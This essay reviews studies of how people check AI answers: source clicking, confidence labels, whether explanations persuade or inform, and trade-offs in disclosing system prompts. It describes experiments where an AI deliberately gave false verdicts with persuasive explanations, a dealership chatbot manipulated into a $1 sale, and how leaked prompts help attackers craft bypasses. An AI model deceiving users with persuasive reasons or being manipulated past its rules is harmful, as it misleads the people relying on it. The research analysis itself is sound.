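Even people asked to judge an answer don't open many sources. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, presented in April 2026, Ouyang and Narechania asked 12 students to evaluate the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems, without mentioning references. The rates of hovering over references and clicking on them stayed below 25% on every system. ChatGPT had the highest rates, about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Most satisfaction scores were above 4 out of 5. The paper doesn't make clear whether the rates are shares of links or of answers. The difference matters because ChatGPT gave about 9.5 references per answer, so clicking on 12% of the links would mean opening about one per answer. The study had only 12 students and used systems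 from July 2025, so the exact rates don't mean much.

People describe themselves as more careful than this. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 US chatbot users. About 95% said they verify answers some of the time, and reviewing the chatbot's sources was among the most common methods. This is compatible with the click data, because someone who opens one link in a hundred does check some of the time. Many also said they look for information elsewhere online, which data on clicks to cited sources would not include.

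### When it makes sense not to click

A low click rate doesn't by itself show that people trust AI answers too much. Checking takes time, and is worth it only if

P(claim is wrong) × P(source reveals the error) × cost of believing it > cost of checking.

Suppose, using made-up figures, that a claim has a 5% chance of being wrong, and that if it is wrong, the linked page has a 50% chance of revealing the error. Checking takes a minute, which the reader values at 50 cents. Someone settling a friendly argument about the height of a building loses almost nothing by being wrong, so they have no reason to click. A buyer who would waste $300 on an unsuitable vacuum cleaner should expect to save 0.05 × 0.5 × $300 = $7.50 by checking, so they should click.

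A click rate of 1% might be sensible if 99 of every 100 searches were like the one about the building. It would be worrying if people clicked just as rarely when they asked about the dose of a medicine. Chapekis and colleagues can't tell these cases apart, because their data don't include what was at stake for the person searching or whether the Overview was right. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, 39% of respondents said they double-check when a subject is important or high-stakes, which suggests that some people weigh the stakes.

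A reader may also recognise the outlet and trust the claim without checking the page. The outlet may deserve that trust, but its name doesn't show that the page supports the claim. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, found that the quality of a cited source had little to do with whether the Overview represented it faithfully. Familiar names would therefore be little help in spotting claims that the cited pages don't support.

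Some people also see a link as evidence of effort. One of eight chatbot users whom Warren and colleagues interviewed said that a link "makes it seem like they actually went in and did research". That impression would have been wrong in the experiment by Ding and colleagues.

### Facts and matters of taste

The effect of sources may depend on the question. *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, January 2026) reported a study in which 21 online workers compared pairs of answers. One answer in each pair drew on relevant passages that covered the question well, while the other covered only one aspect of it or came from the model's memory. Participants first said which answer they trusted more, then judged the same pair again with added notes about its sources or coverage. In the tests of sources, the better answer came with a list of supporting passages, and the other carried a note that it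 had "no traceable origin".

Participants preferred the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without the notes and in 165 with them. In their comments on factual questions, people often said they had chosen an answer because of its sources. On subjective questions, they tended to dismiss the sources, and one wrote that "Sources are not needed for subjective questions". The evidence for this contrast is tentative because it comes only from the comments, and Łajewska and Balog didn't randomly vary whether a question was factual or subjective.

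The rise from 84 to 165 is encouraging, but it doesn't show that people became better at recognising true answers. "Better" was partly defined as "based on good sources", and participants could see from the notes which answer had them. The notes were also always truthful, and a commercial assistant is unlikely to tell users that its answer can't be traced to anything.

If people do ignore sources on matters of taste, they may miss a shop's hidden influence on product recommendations. The Alder's weight is a fact, but whether it is the best vacuum cleaner for a small flat is partly a matter of opinion. The shop's preference would affect that opinion, and a buyer might not think to ask for a source for it.

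### Labels compared with the truth

Sources and statements of the AI's confidence are both factuality indicators, features meant to help users judge whether an answer is true. Warren and colleagues, whose paper appeared in October 2026, tested both on 5,151 US chatbot users in June 2025. Each person saw a screenshot of one correct or wrong answer about plant care, physics or medicine. One wrong answer recommended watering a snake plant every day and keeping it in direct sunlight. Another gave a starting dose for a blood pressure drug that was five times too high.

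Participants could barely tell correct answers from wrong ones, rating their accuracy at 3.78 and 3.63 on average on a scale from 1 to 5. Answers with source icons averaged 3.79, but after correction for multiple comparisons, ratings did not differ significantly between any two indicators or between any indicator and none. Source icons did produce slightly more trust than confidence shown as a percentage.

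Warren and colleagues varied the stated confidence level independently of whether the answer was right. On average, people rated the accuracy of answers marked high-confidence at 3.77 and those marked low-confidence at 3.62. The marking changed people's ratings about as much as whether the answers were right. Well-founded confidence levels could therefore help users, but an assistant that sounded sure of everything would mislead them just as effectively.

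Once participants learned whether the answer was correct, the type of indicator no longer had a significant effect on trust. This isn't very reassuring, because in ordinary use people aren't told whether an answer is correct. The screenshots also had no working links, so the experiment measured only how people respond to sources they can't open.

### When readers see the source itself

The evidence on people who don't open links is almost entirely about trust. Links seem to raise trust slightly, even when one of them is bad, and none of these experiments shows that an unopened link helps anyone recognise a wrong answer. To test whether reading a source improves accuracy, researchers need to show people the source and include some answers known to be wrong.

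In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), participants judged details, such as a study's location, that an AI had supposedly extracted from three news articles about the conservation of threatened animals. About 30% of the details were deliberately wrong, including one that gave a study's location as Canada instead of Scotland. Some participants had the full article, and others had only the three paragraphs that best matched the AI's answer.

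People with the three paragraphs judged the details about as accurately as those with the full article, and faster. A third group received an AI-written explanation instead and caught fewer of the errors. Irons and colleagues suggest the full article may be better for more complex answers, such as a list of recommended actions.

No group judged the details without help, so the study doesn't show how much either form of the source improved accuracy. Checking was also the participants' only task, unlike for somebody shopping for a vacuum cleaner. But Warren and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues with a similar result. People who verified the sources became better at deciding when to rely on an AI's answer, though they still accepted some wrong ones.

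An assistant could make checking easier by showing the relevant passage beside each claim, as several of Warren and colleagues' interviewees wanted. Checking would then be worthwhile for less important questions too. But a short passage could leave out a qualification, such as the words "on hard floors" in the magazine's test of the Alder.

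## Do explanations improve judgement or merely persuade?

Few assistants show a source passage beside each claim, but nearly all give reasons for their answers. An assistant asked whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil will usually answer yes or no and then give some population figures. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) call such supporting details an explanation in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. These details are reasons to think the answer is right, but they may not be what led the model to it.

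Explanations could help people recognise wrong answers, or they could make people accept more answers, whether right or wrong. People's overall accuracy doesn't show which of these is happening.

### Two numbers behind accuracy

Suppose a system is right with frequency a. When it is right, people accept its answer at rate A. When it is wrong, they still reach the right answer at rate R. Their accuracy is then

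accuracy = aA + (1 − a)R.

Underreliance lowers A, and overreliance lowers R. On a yes-or-no question, anyone who rejects a wrong answer is right, so R is the share of wrong answers that people reject. With more options, someone can reject the system's wrong answer and choose another wrong one.

If an explanation changes A by ΔA and R by ΔR, it raises accuracy when

a × ΔA + (1 − a) × ΔR > 0.

If an explanation is purely persuasive and makes people 10 percentage points more likely to accept any answer to a yes-or-no question, they accept right answers 10 points more often and reject wrong ones 10 points less often. Their accuracy changes by (2a − 1) × 10 points, where a is the share of answers the system gets right. If the system is right 90% of the time, people gain 8 points without getting any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If it is right half the time, they gain nothing.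 Researchers often choose which questions to include, and that choice determines a and therefore how useful a persuasive explanation will look.

An experiment therefore needs to report A and R separately. If R rises and A doesn't fall, people's judgement has probably improved. If A rises and R falls, the explanation may only have persuaded them.

### Law school questions and picture puzzles

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, report both rates. They split 80 university students into four groups of 20 and gave them ten hard logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, along with ChatGPT-5's answers. They chose six questions the model had answered correctly and four it had answered incorrectly, so a was 0.6.

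| Shown with the model's answer | A | R | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Human expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Model's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The formula reproduces the accuracies. For the group that saw the model's explanations, it gives 0.6 × 0.892 + 0.4 × 0.475 ≈ 0.725. Of that group's 24-point gain over the group with bare answers, 16 points came from accepting more right answers and 8 from correcting more wrong ones. Persuasion alone would have lowered R, the share of wrong answers that students corrected, so the explanations seem to have helped students reason about the questions. Only this group scored above 60%, which is what students would have scored by copying every answer.

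Even this group failed to correct 52.5% of the model's errors. The rise in R is also less certain than the rise in accuracy, because Cohen and colleagues report the same test statistic, 22.30, for both, which looks like a copying mistake. No group worked without AI, so the study doesn't show how often students who corrected the model would have answered correctly on their own.

Explanations helped much less with a different kind of problem. In a second study, 100 students solved puzzles by finding the missing picture in a grid of abstract shapes. Students without AI got 24.6% right. Those who saw an AI's answers, which were again 60% correct, got between 53.5% and 60.5% right. Also seeing a written explanation, a heat map of the important parts of the picture, or probabilities made no significant difference.

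With written explanations, A was 84.2% and R was 16.2%. With probabilities, A was 75.8% and R was 37.5%. This looks like persuasion, but the differences in R between the groups fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). The two groups also saw answers from different AI models, so they weren't correcting the same errors.

A smaller study with 27 students separated the effect of the explanation from that of the answer. The students first solved each puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw a written explanation or a heat map. Seeing the answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%, but seeing the explanation didn't raise it further (48.8%). Their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, went from 3.66 to 3.61 after the answer, then rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

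Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit written problems. A student can compare each step of an argument with the question, but must first turn a description of shapes back into a picture. This is plausible, but the models and the quality of their explanations also differed between the studies, so the experiments can't isolate the cause.

### Explanations with and without sources

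Kim and colleagues tested explanations on questions of fact, where there may be no argument to follow. In August 2024, 308 US adults each answered eight yes-or-no or two-option questions with help from a fictional AI system called Theta. Theta's answer was right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without three clickable sources. Each person saw all eight combinations once, so Theta was right half the time. Participants got no feedback during the experiment on whether an answer was right.

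The last column of the table shows the formula's result for a system that is right 90% of the time, assuming A and R stay the same, but people might well treat a better system differently.

| Theta's answer came with | A | R | Accuracy, a = 0.5 | Accuracy, a = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
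| Both | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Without sources, an explanation made people 11.0 points more likely to accept a right answer and 4.6 points more likely to accept a wrong one. The second increase could be due to chance in a sample of this size. But when sources were present, explanations also raised acceptance of wrong answers by 8.7 points, so the pattern is fairly consistent.

Sources on their own raised acceptance of right answers by 6.2 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10.0, as we would expect if they improved judgement. But most assistants explain their answers, so the effect of adding sources to an explanation matters more in practice. Adding them lowered acceptance of wrong answers from 82.8% to 76.9%, about the same as with neither sources nor an explanation.

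The best format also depends on how accurate the system is. By the formula, users are more accurate with sources alone than with explanations alone until the system is right about 75% of the time. Above that, they are more accurate with explanations alone because there are fewer errors to miss. A company that measured only its users' accuracy could therefore prefer the format that leaves them worse at catching mistakes.

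People opened a source in only about a quarter of the cases when they could, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a source got the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. People who opened a source still got most of these questions wrong, even though the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Participants also chose whether to open a source, so some of the 12.8-point gap may exist because more careful people were more likely to open one.

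Clicking probably doesn't explain the whole benefit of sources. Sources raised R by about 8 points, averaged over answers with and without explanations. People clicked in a quarter of cases, so for clicks to explain the whole gain, each would have had to raise the chance of a correct answer by about 32 points. Some of the gain may be chance, or the links may have made people think harder about the answer even when they didn't open them.

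### Reasons that contradict the answer

Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People accepted wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent.

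A contradiction therefore helped, but about seven in ten people still accepted an answer that its own figures disproved. The comparison covers only three questions, and Kim and colleagues didn't add the contradictions on purpose, so those questions may have differed in other ways.

When an explanation had no sources, people rated the quality of its justification at 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones, so they evidently couldn't tell good reasons from bad. This is partly because Kim and colleagues used only questions that people in a pilot study did worse on than if they had guessed, so participants had little knowledge of their own to compare with the explanation.

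Asking for more explanation didn't help much either. In an earlier study by the same team, 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT, then tried again, asking it to do things like explain step by step or say why it might be wrong. They kept their original answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8. The study is too small for firm conclusions, but it suggests that people who keep questioning an assistant may become more confident without becoming more likely to be right.

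### Accuracy that hides missed errors

The experiment by Irons and colleagues shows how much an overall score can hide. The 162 participants used a full news article, three retrieved passages or an AI-written explanation to check details that an AI had supposedly extracted from the article. About 70% of the details were right, so a was roughly 0.7.

Irons and colleagues report accuracy and the share of details that people accepted. That share is

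accepted = aA + (1 − a)(1 − R),

and solving this together with the accuracy formula gives estimates of A and R.

| Support | Seconds per detail | Accuracy | Accepted | A (estimated) | R (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | 91% | 74% |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | 84% | 81% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | 98% | 40% |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. But people with the explanation caught about 40% of the errors, half as many as people with the passages. They were just as confident in their judgements and had more trust in the AI that had produced the details.

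If the AI had been right 95% of the time, with A and R unchanged, the explanation group would have scored about 95% and the passage group about 84%. The explanation would have looked like the best tool even though it caused people to miss most of the AI's errors.

Two features of the experiment probably made the explanations more persuasive. Irons and colleagues instructed the model to justify each detail, including the wrong ones, though it sometimes pointed out the error instead. They also told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, which gave people a good reason to defer to what they thought was an independent check. Because the explanation group couldn't open the article, the experiment tested explanations as a replacement for the source, which is a harsher test than giving people both.

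In an exploratory analysis, the harm occurred mainly in longer answers, such as lists of threats to an animal. For short facts like the location of a study, the form of support made no significant difference to accuracy.

### Making the reasons more persuasive

If explanations work by persuasion, more persuasive wording should have a larger effect. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested this on 320 people in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. Participants read a short profile and predicted whether a student would pass a class or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. GPT-4o did the same task and was right about two thirds of the time for students and three quarters of the time for incomes. Some participants saw only its prediction, while others also saw an explanation in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive language.

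Explanations had no significant effect on accuracy, but people followed the AI significantly more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave none. The increase was borderline significant with persuasive wording and seemed to fade with extreme wording. Stronger language therefore isn't always more persuasive, and exaggeration may put people off.

In an unplanned analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. People who saw only the predictions followed right ones noticeably more often than wrong ones, and this gap was smaller among people who also saw explanations. Participants received feedback after each of their 20 decisions, so they had some opportunity to learn when not to follow the AI.

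These explanations gave people very little to check. A student's absences and study time affect the chance of passing, but even a careful reader could not tell from them whether the student passed.

### Explanations for lies

An explanation can also support a deliberately wrong verdict. Danry (2025) reports an experiment in which 589 people rated news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), then saw an AI's verdict and could revise their rating. About half of the verdicts were deliberately wrong. Some people, chosen at random, saw only "This is true" or "This is false", while others also saw reasons written by GPT-3, a much older model than today's.

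When the model gave only a wrong verdict, belief in false headlines rose by 0.71 points and belief in true ones fell by 1.72. When it also gave reasons, these beliefs moved a further 0.32 and 0.72 points in the wrong direction, a little under half the effect of the verdict alone.

*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, gives the example of a false headline announcing that Planned Parenthood was holding an "Abort-a-Palooza". The explanation supported the headline with details of a nationwide bus tour, which sound specific but don't show that such an event existed.

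Both versions conclude that deceptive explanations persuade more than honest ones. This finding is less certain than the effect of adding reasons, because the comparison wasn't preregistered and it relies on how far people moved their ratings. People whose first guess was roughly right have further to move when the AI contradicts them.

The earlier version wrongly lists "The black box in a plane is black" as a true statement. It then labels as deceptive an explanation that correctly says the box is bright orange. The example comes from a separate set of trivia questions and doesn't affect the headline results, but it shows that the researchers' fact-checking missed at least one error.

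For false headlines, the deceptive explanations were less effective when their reasons would not have supported the verdict even if true. Belief was 0.35 points lower than with logically valid reasons. For true headlines, the difference wasn't significant. People who did better on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly less affected by the wrong explanations. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe it when the AI gave reasons for calling it true.

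### Cheaper checking or a better impression?

Explanations had disappointing results even before chatbots. A 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, cited by Marusich and colleagues, found that explanations often didn't improve people's decisions more than the AI's prediction alone did. It covered older kinds of explanation, such as lists of the features that most affected a prediction.

One account of these failures is that explanations work mainly by making a good impression. Danry cites a 1978 experiment in which people were more willing to grant a request if it came with a reason, even a trivial one. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) argues that a confident tone, a tidy structure and citations make language models' answers sound expert. Readers may mistake this polish for reliability, especially because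 models use the same fluent style when they are wrong.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue instead that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit, and that an explanation helps only if it makes checking easier. Many earlier experiments gave people explanations that saved them no work. In one, participants estimated the calories in a photographed meal, and the explanation gave estimates for each ingredient. Checking all of these takes about as much effort as estimating the meal's calories directly.

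Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five studies in which 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance in harder mazes, where finding the exit unaided took much more work, but not in easy ones. Overreliance also fell when the explanations were easier to understand and when people earned more money for a correct answer. These changes shouldn't have mattered if people were simply unable to resist an explanation.

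R should rise if explanations make answers easier to check, and fall if they just make a better impression. The LSAT result fits easier checking, because finding a bad step in a written solution takes less work than solving a hard logic problem. Theta's contradictory explanations also fit, because anyone can see that 213 million is less than two thirds of 430 million.

Theta's consistent explanations and those in the news article experiment fit persuasion better than improved judgement. A reader can't discover that a population figure is wrong by reading it more closely. Short explanations aren't necessarily easy to check, either. Those by Irons and colleagues took the least time to read but were the hardest to verify, because people had no article to compare them with.

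The picture puzzles are harder to explain by the effort of checking. Students had everything they needed to check the explanation on the page, yet explanations didn't help. Perhaps translating words into shapes took too much effort. But one could explain almost any failure this way after the fact. The effort account is most convincing when researchers measure or vary the effort in advance, as Vasconcelos and colleagues did.

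Within the same experiment, explanations can also improve some readers' judgement and merely persuade others. One reader may check the steps, while another is reassured just because steps are given.

### Putting the evidence in the same window

If the effort of checking matters, people should check more when the evidence is already on the screen. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims to fact-check. For each claim, an AI gave a verdict, its certainty as a percentage, and two documents that participants could open in the same window. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty. Participants could use the verdict or decide the claim needed more research.

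About 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. Participants opened sources far less often in the experiment with Theta, where the sources were links to outside pages. Other differences may have contributed, since this task was entirely about evidence and the researchers had told participants that the documents were reasonably reliable.

Explanations reduced this checking. Among people without one, 83% opened every document, compared with 55–57% of those who had one. Yet explanations had no significant effect on how often people used the AI's verdicts:

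| Explanation | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

Warren and colleagues take this as a sign that explanations need not cause overreliance when people also have the evidence. That may be true, but the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The use of wrong verdicts rose by 4 points after the verdict was explained, close to the 4.6 points for Theta's explanations. The clearer result is that people rejected nearly two thirds of the wrong verdicts, whichever explanation they saw. This rate is not directly comparable with R in the other studies, because asking for more research is easier than finding the right answer.

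In a trial run of the experiment with five participants, the first three concentrated on reading the documents and mostly ignored the AI. The researchers then changed the task and added a five-minute limit so that people would pay attention to the AI. With short documents and no deadline, people may do well by reading the evidence themselves.

Evidence in the same window would make some reasons easy for the vacuum cleaner buyer to check. If the assistant recommends the Alder because it weighs less than its rival, the buyer could compare the weights on the two product pages. But the buyer could confirm every stated reason and still not learn about the shop's repair policy. The formula is also hard to apply to such a purchase. Every experiment here used questions with known correct answers, and Ibrahim and colleagues point out that overreliance is harder to detect when there is no agreed right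 answer.

### Does it help to think first?

If people accept explanations without much thought, a product could make them think before they see one, for example by delaying it or asking for their own answer first. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing functions.

An earlier study, summarised by Vasconcelos and colleagues, found that these measures reduced reliance on wrong predictions but also on right ones, so they brought no clear overall gain. The formula shows how such a change can lower accuracy. If people become 10 percentage points less likely to accept any answer to a yes-or-no question, R rises by 10 points and A falls by 10. Their accuracy then drops by 8 points if the system is right 90% of the time, but rises by 4 if it is right only 30% of the time.

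Participants in that study also performed best in the versions they liked and trusted least. A company that chose designs based on what its users preferred would probably discard the most effective ones.

Asking people for their own answer first also helps researchers measure reliance. In the experiment with Theta, people accepted 78.2% of wrong answers that came with neither an explanation nor sources. But the questions were so misleading that many people would have been wrong without Theta's help, so this figure doesn't show how often Theta led them astray. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) recommend recording what people think before they see the AI's advice, so that researchers can count how often good advice corrects a mistake and how often bad advice turns a right answer into a wrong one.

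Casolin and colleagues used this method to test 274 people and found that adding explanations to the AI's advice had no benefit over the advice alone. They tried highlighting the features that influenced the AI's predictions, showing similar examples, and doing both. Explanations with examples seemed to make the AI's predictions easier to understand, but people who saw them relied more on wrong advice.

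Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's may make people stubborn as well as careful. In the study by Cohen and colleagues, students solved picture puzzles alone before seeing the AI's answer. When the AI disagreed with them, the students least confident in their first answer switched to the AI's 81.8% of the time, and the most confident switched 35.9% of the time. This is sensible only if their confidence was justified. Across all these disagreements, students ended up with the right answer 62.0% of the time when the AI was right, so they missed more than a third of the opportunities to correct themselves. When the AI was wrong, they ended up right 33.7% of the time. The study can't show whether thinking first helped, because no group skipped that step.

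Gentler prompts have had some success. In a study by Bo and colleagues, cited by Marusich and colleagues, a disclaimer that stayed on the screen tended to help people rely on the AI appropriately. Other interventions in the study reduced overreliance but slowed decisions.

More ambitiously, an AI could ask a question instead of giving a verdict. Danry describes an earlier experiment in which an AI used what it knew about a statement to ask a question about its logic. People who saw such questions became better at spotting logically flawed statements than people who received no help or people who received explanations from a system that was always right. This suggests that readers can learn more from working out a flaw than from being told about it. But Danry warns that a deceptive system could also ask misleading questions, and that people might find this harder to detect because they would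 feel they had reached the conclusion themselves.

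## What are the costs of showing users more?

Besides a few source passages, operators could show users the system prompt, the memories the software used and every page it fetched. Most show little of this, and the usual reasons are security, trade secrets and the risk that people will manipulate the system.

Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, warn against taking such reasons at face value, because a company can cite the risk from attackers or competitors when it really wants to hide careless or self-serving design. But a self-serving reason can still be a good one, so it makes sense to check each reason separately. They focus mainly on decisions about people, such as those on loans and job applications, though they include language models.

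### Help to attackers

Someone who can read a system prompt can see which requests the operator tried to block, then look for wording the rules don't cover. A website's author could also tailor hidden commands to the tools listed in the prompt. Lin and colleagues, who want outsiders to audit prompts, accept that these risks make secrecy partly legitimate.

One reply is the principle of open design, which holds that security should never depend on hiding how a system works. *Publish Your Threat Models!* (2025) applies this to threat models, in which software makers list how someone might attack their product. A company that is afraid to publish one may have a weakness it should fix. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also predicts that "security through obscurity" will fail for AI, and favours coordinated reporting of flaws.

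The principle applies less well to a language model than to a lock. A lock stays safe when everyone knows its design because the key is still secret. A system prompt has no equivalent of a key, and models don't always follow its rules, so knowing the exact wording may help somebody find a way around them. But keeping the prompt secret is weak protection too, because determined attackers can already find many products' prompts on GitHub, where few ordinary users will look.

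Operators can also enforce the most important limits outside the prompt. Lin and colleagues mention a car dealership's chatbot that agreed to sell a $76,000 vehicle for $1. If an employee had to approve every sale, the dealer could publish the whole prompt without running that risk. Revealing a line such as "Prefer brands we can repair" would hardly help an attacker.

### Trade secrets

A good prompt can take a lot of trial and error to write, and a competitor could copy it in seconds. If rivals can take the result for free, companies have less reason to do the work.

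Cofone and Strandburg reply that secrecy benefits society only when companies couldn't otherwise recover their investment. Often they can, because they were first to market or because copyright or patents protect them. When a public body commissions a system, it has already paid for the work through the contract.

A company can also disclose some information and keep the rest secret. Cofone and Strandburg imagine that Amazon had built a perfect model for picking engineers. Amazon might reasonably hide the model's inner workings from Google and Meta, but describing the data, its sources and its labels would hardly help them copy the model.

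The same applies to prompts, since the part that matters to a buyer is rarely the part that was hard to write. The shop needed no research to come up with its repair policy. If it published the policy, the shop might lose some sales without harming innovation, and some buyers would end up with a machine they liked better.

### Personal data

A full record of the context could expose private information. If a family shares a tablet and an answer comes with a note that it took someone's pregnancy into account, the next person to look at the screen would learn about the pregnancy. At work, an assistant might search files that belong to several people, and even a list of the files it read could disclose something confidential through a title like "Redundancy plan, March".

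Hiding the memories from the user they describe does little for that user's privacy, because the software uses them anyway. A product could show users their own memories when they click and list only files they already have permission to open. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* similarly argues that, more generally, companies can often improve transparency or privacy without giving up the other, because the technology and its norms are still immature.

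Showing more to outside auditors is harder, because logs of real conversations contain people's private information. Auditors could use invented customers instead, but they might miss problems that only appear in real conversations.

### Gaming by sellers

Cofone and Strandburg define gaming as behaviour that earns people a good result they don't deserve. They argue that a disclosure seriously increases it only if four conditions hold. Applied to sellers who want an assistant to recommend their products, the conditions are:

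1. The system relies on an imperfect stand-in for quality, such as the wording of a page.
2. The disclosure concerns something the seller can change.
3. The change costs the seller less than it brings in.
4. The change makes the product look better without making it better.

Some claims about gaming fail this test. New York City's school officials cite the risk of gaming as a reason not to disclose how their admissions lottery works. But the lottery combines priority rules with random numbers, and parents can't change their child's random number.

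Sellers can easily meet ranking rules they know about, because rewriting a web page takes little effort. If a search company announced that it favoured pages with comparison tables, sellers would soon add useless tables to their pages. That is a good reason to show the exact ranking rules only to an auditor.

Showing users the pages behind one answer is much less risky. Sellers can ask the assistant the same question, or use a method like the one by Zhang and colleagues to measure which pages AI search cites, so hiding the list from buyers keeps little from sellers willing to pay for such measurements. Some reactions to disclosure would be welcome. For example, a manufacturer might learn that assistants favour independent tests and commission one.

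### Readers' time

The average prompt from late 2025 in Lin and colleagues' audit was over 30,000 characters long and would take about 20 minutes to read. The longer text they used for Claude Opus 4.6 would take over an hour. In Neumann and colleagues' survey, information overload was one of the main worries about transparency, though more than half of the participants saw no reason against transparency.

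Checking links also takes time. One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees said they would probably skip the sources when "in a rush". Interviewees preferred designs that quoted the source, partly because they took less effort to check.

Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, took this idea further with an interface for questions about scientific papers. It works in three stages:

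1. In advance, a language model splits each paper into separate claims, and a similarity search finds the sentences that support each one.
2. When someone asks a question, one model answers it and another splits the answer into claims.
3. The system matches the answer's claims with the papers' claims on the same question.

When a user clicks a claim in the answer, PaperTrail shows the matching claim from a paper, with its evidence. It also uses red cards to show relevant claims that the answer left out, which ordinary citations can't reveal.

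Twenty-six NASA researchers and engineers used PaperTrail for one task and an ordinary interface for another. In the ordinary interface, clicking a highlighted sentence showed the source text behind it. In each task, they had about 20 minutes to edit a 300-word AI-written draft about papers on Mars exploration.

| Average result | Ordinary interface | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
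| Similarity of the final text to the AI's draft (1 = unchanged) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in their edits and final text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability score | 5.05 | 4.48 |

People trusted the model less with PaperTrail, but they edited its draft no more than they did without it. Only the differences in trust and usability were statistically significant. More than half of the participants mentioned a lack of time, and the system took about 90 seconds to respond to a new question. One participant said the time limit made them depend on the AI more.

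The similarity score is a crude measure, so it doesn't establish that lower trust leaves behaviour unchanged. Rewriting a paragraph that was already good would change the score far more than correcting one crucial number. Martin-Boyle and colleagues didn't assess whether the edits improved the text, and they point out that some people may have left the draft alone because they expected PaperTrail to flag any problems.

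Usability may have suffered more than the table suggests. The researchers left out 12 people who had finished the study, including some who said the delays had kept them from engaging with the information.

### False reassurance

A detailed display can make people think they have seen everything. For example, Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that, for current models, the company publishes only one version of Claude's core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Someone who asks Claude to search for vacuum cleaners and then looks up the published prompt may be reading a different version from the one used in their chat.

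In tests, PaperTrail's method for extracting claims missed 12% of the claims in one reference collection and 38% in another, though the second collection was itself machine-made and noisy. An answer may therefore have left something out even if no red cards appear.

People can also read too much into a short label. One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees took high confidence to mean that the AI had "double-checked" its answer, so they wouldn't need to. Random citations may have had a similar effect in Ding and colleagues' experiment. Displayed reasoning can look more complete than it is, especially if training has penalised what the model writes there.

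Critics call disclosure that changes nothing important "transparency washing", but *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* argues that public information lets journalists, researchers and governments hold companies to account. Users can benefit from this scrutiny without reading the information themselves, as when Willison compared two of Claude's prompts within days of a release. Displays would also be less likely to give false reassurance if they stated what they leave out, for example "17 other pages not shown".

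### A private audit with a public result

Lin and colleagues propose a compromise between secrecy and publication. Before releasing a product, developers would submit their prompts to independent auditors, who would keep the text confidential and check it for problems such as manipulation, conflicts of interest and missing safeguards. Prompts that met the standards could earn a public certificate, and developers whose prompts failed would get a report on how to fix them.

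Having auditors certify prompts instead of publishing them would keep the prompts from attackers and competitors, and users would have almost nothing to read. But xAI changed one of Grok's prompts three times in a week, and each edit like that would make a certificate outdated. Auditors also have a reason to be lenient if developers choose and pay them.

An audit's usefulness to buyers also depends on the auditors' standards. Auditors might reasonably approve a preference for repairable brands because it isn't harmful. The buyer would then see a certificate without learning about the preference.

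Checking only a prompt's text could also create what Neumann and colleagues call a "false sense of control", because models don't reliably follow their prompts. An auditor with access to the prompt could solve this by testing the answers too. Unlike the buyer, the auditor could delete the shop's repair line, measure how the recommendation changes, and publish the result without revealing the rest of the prompt.

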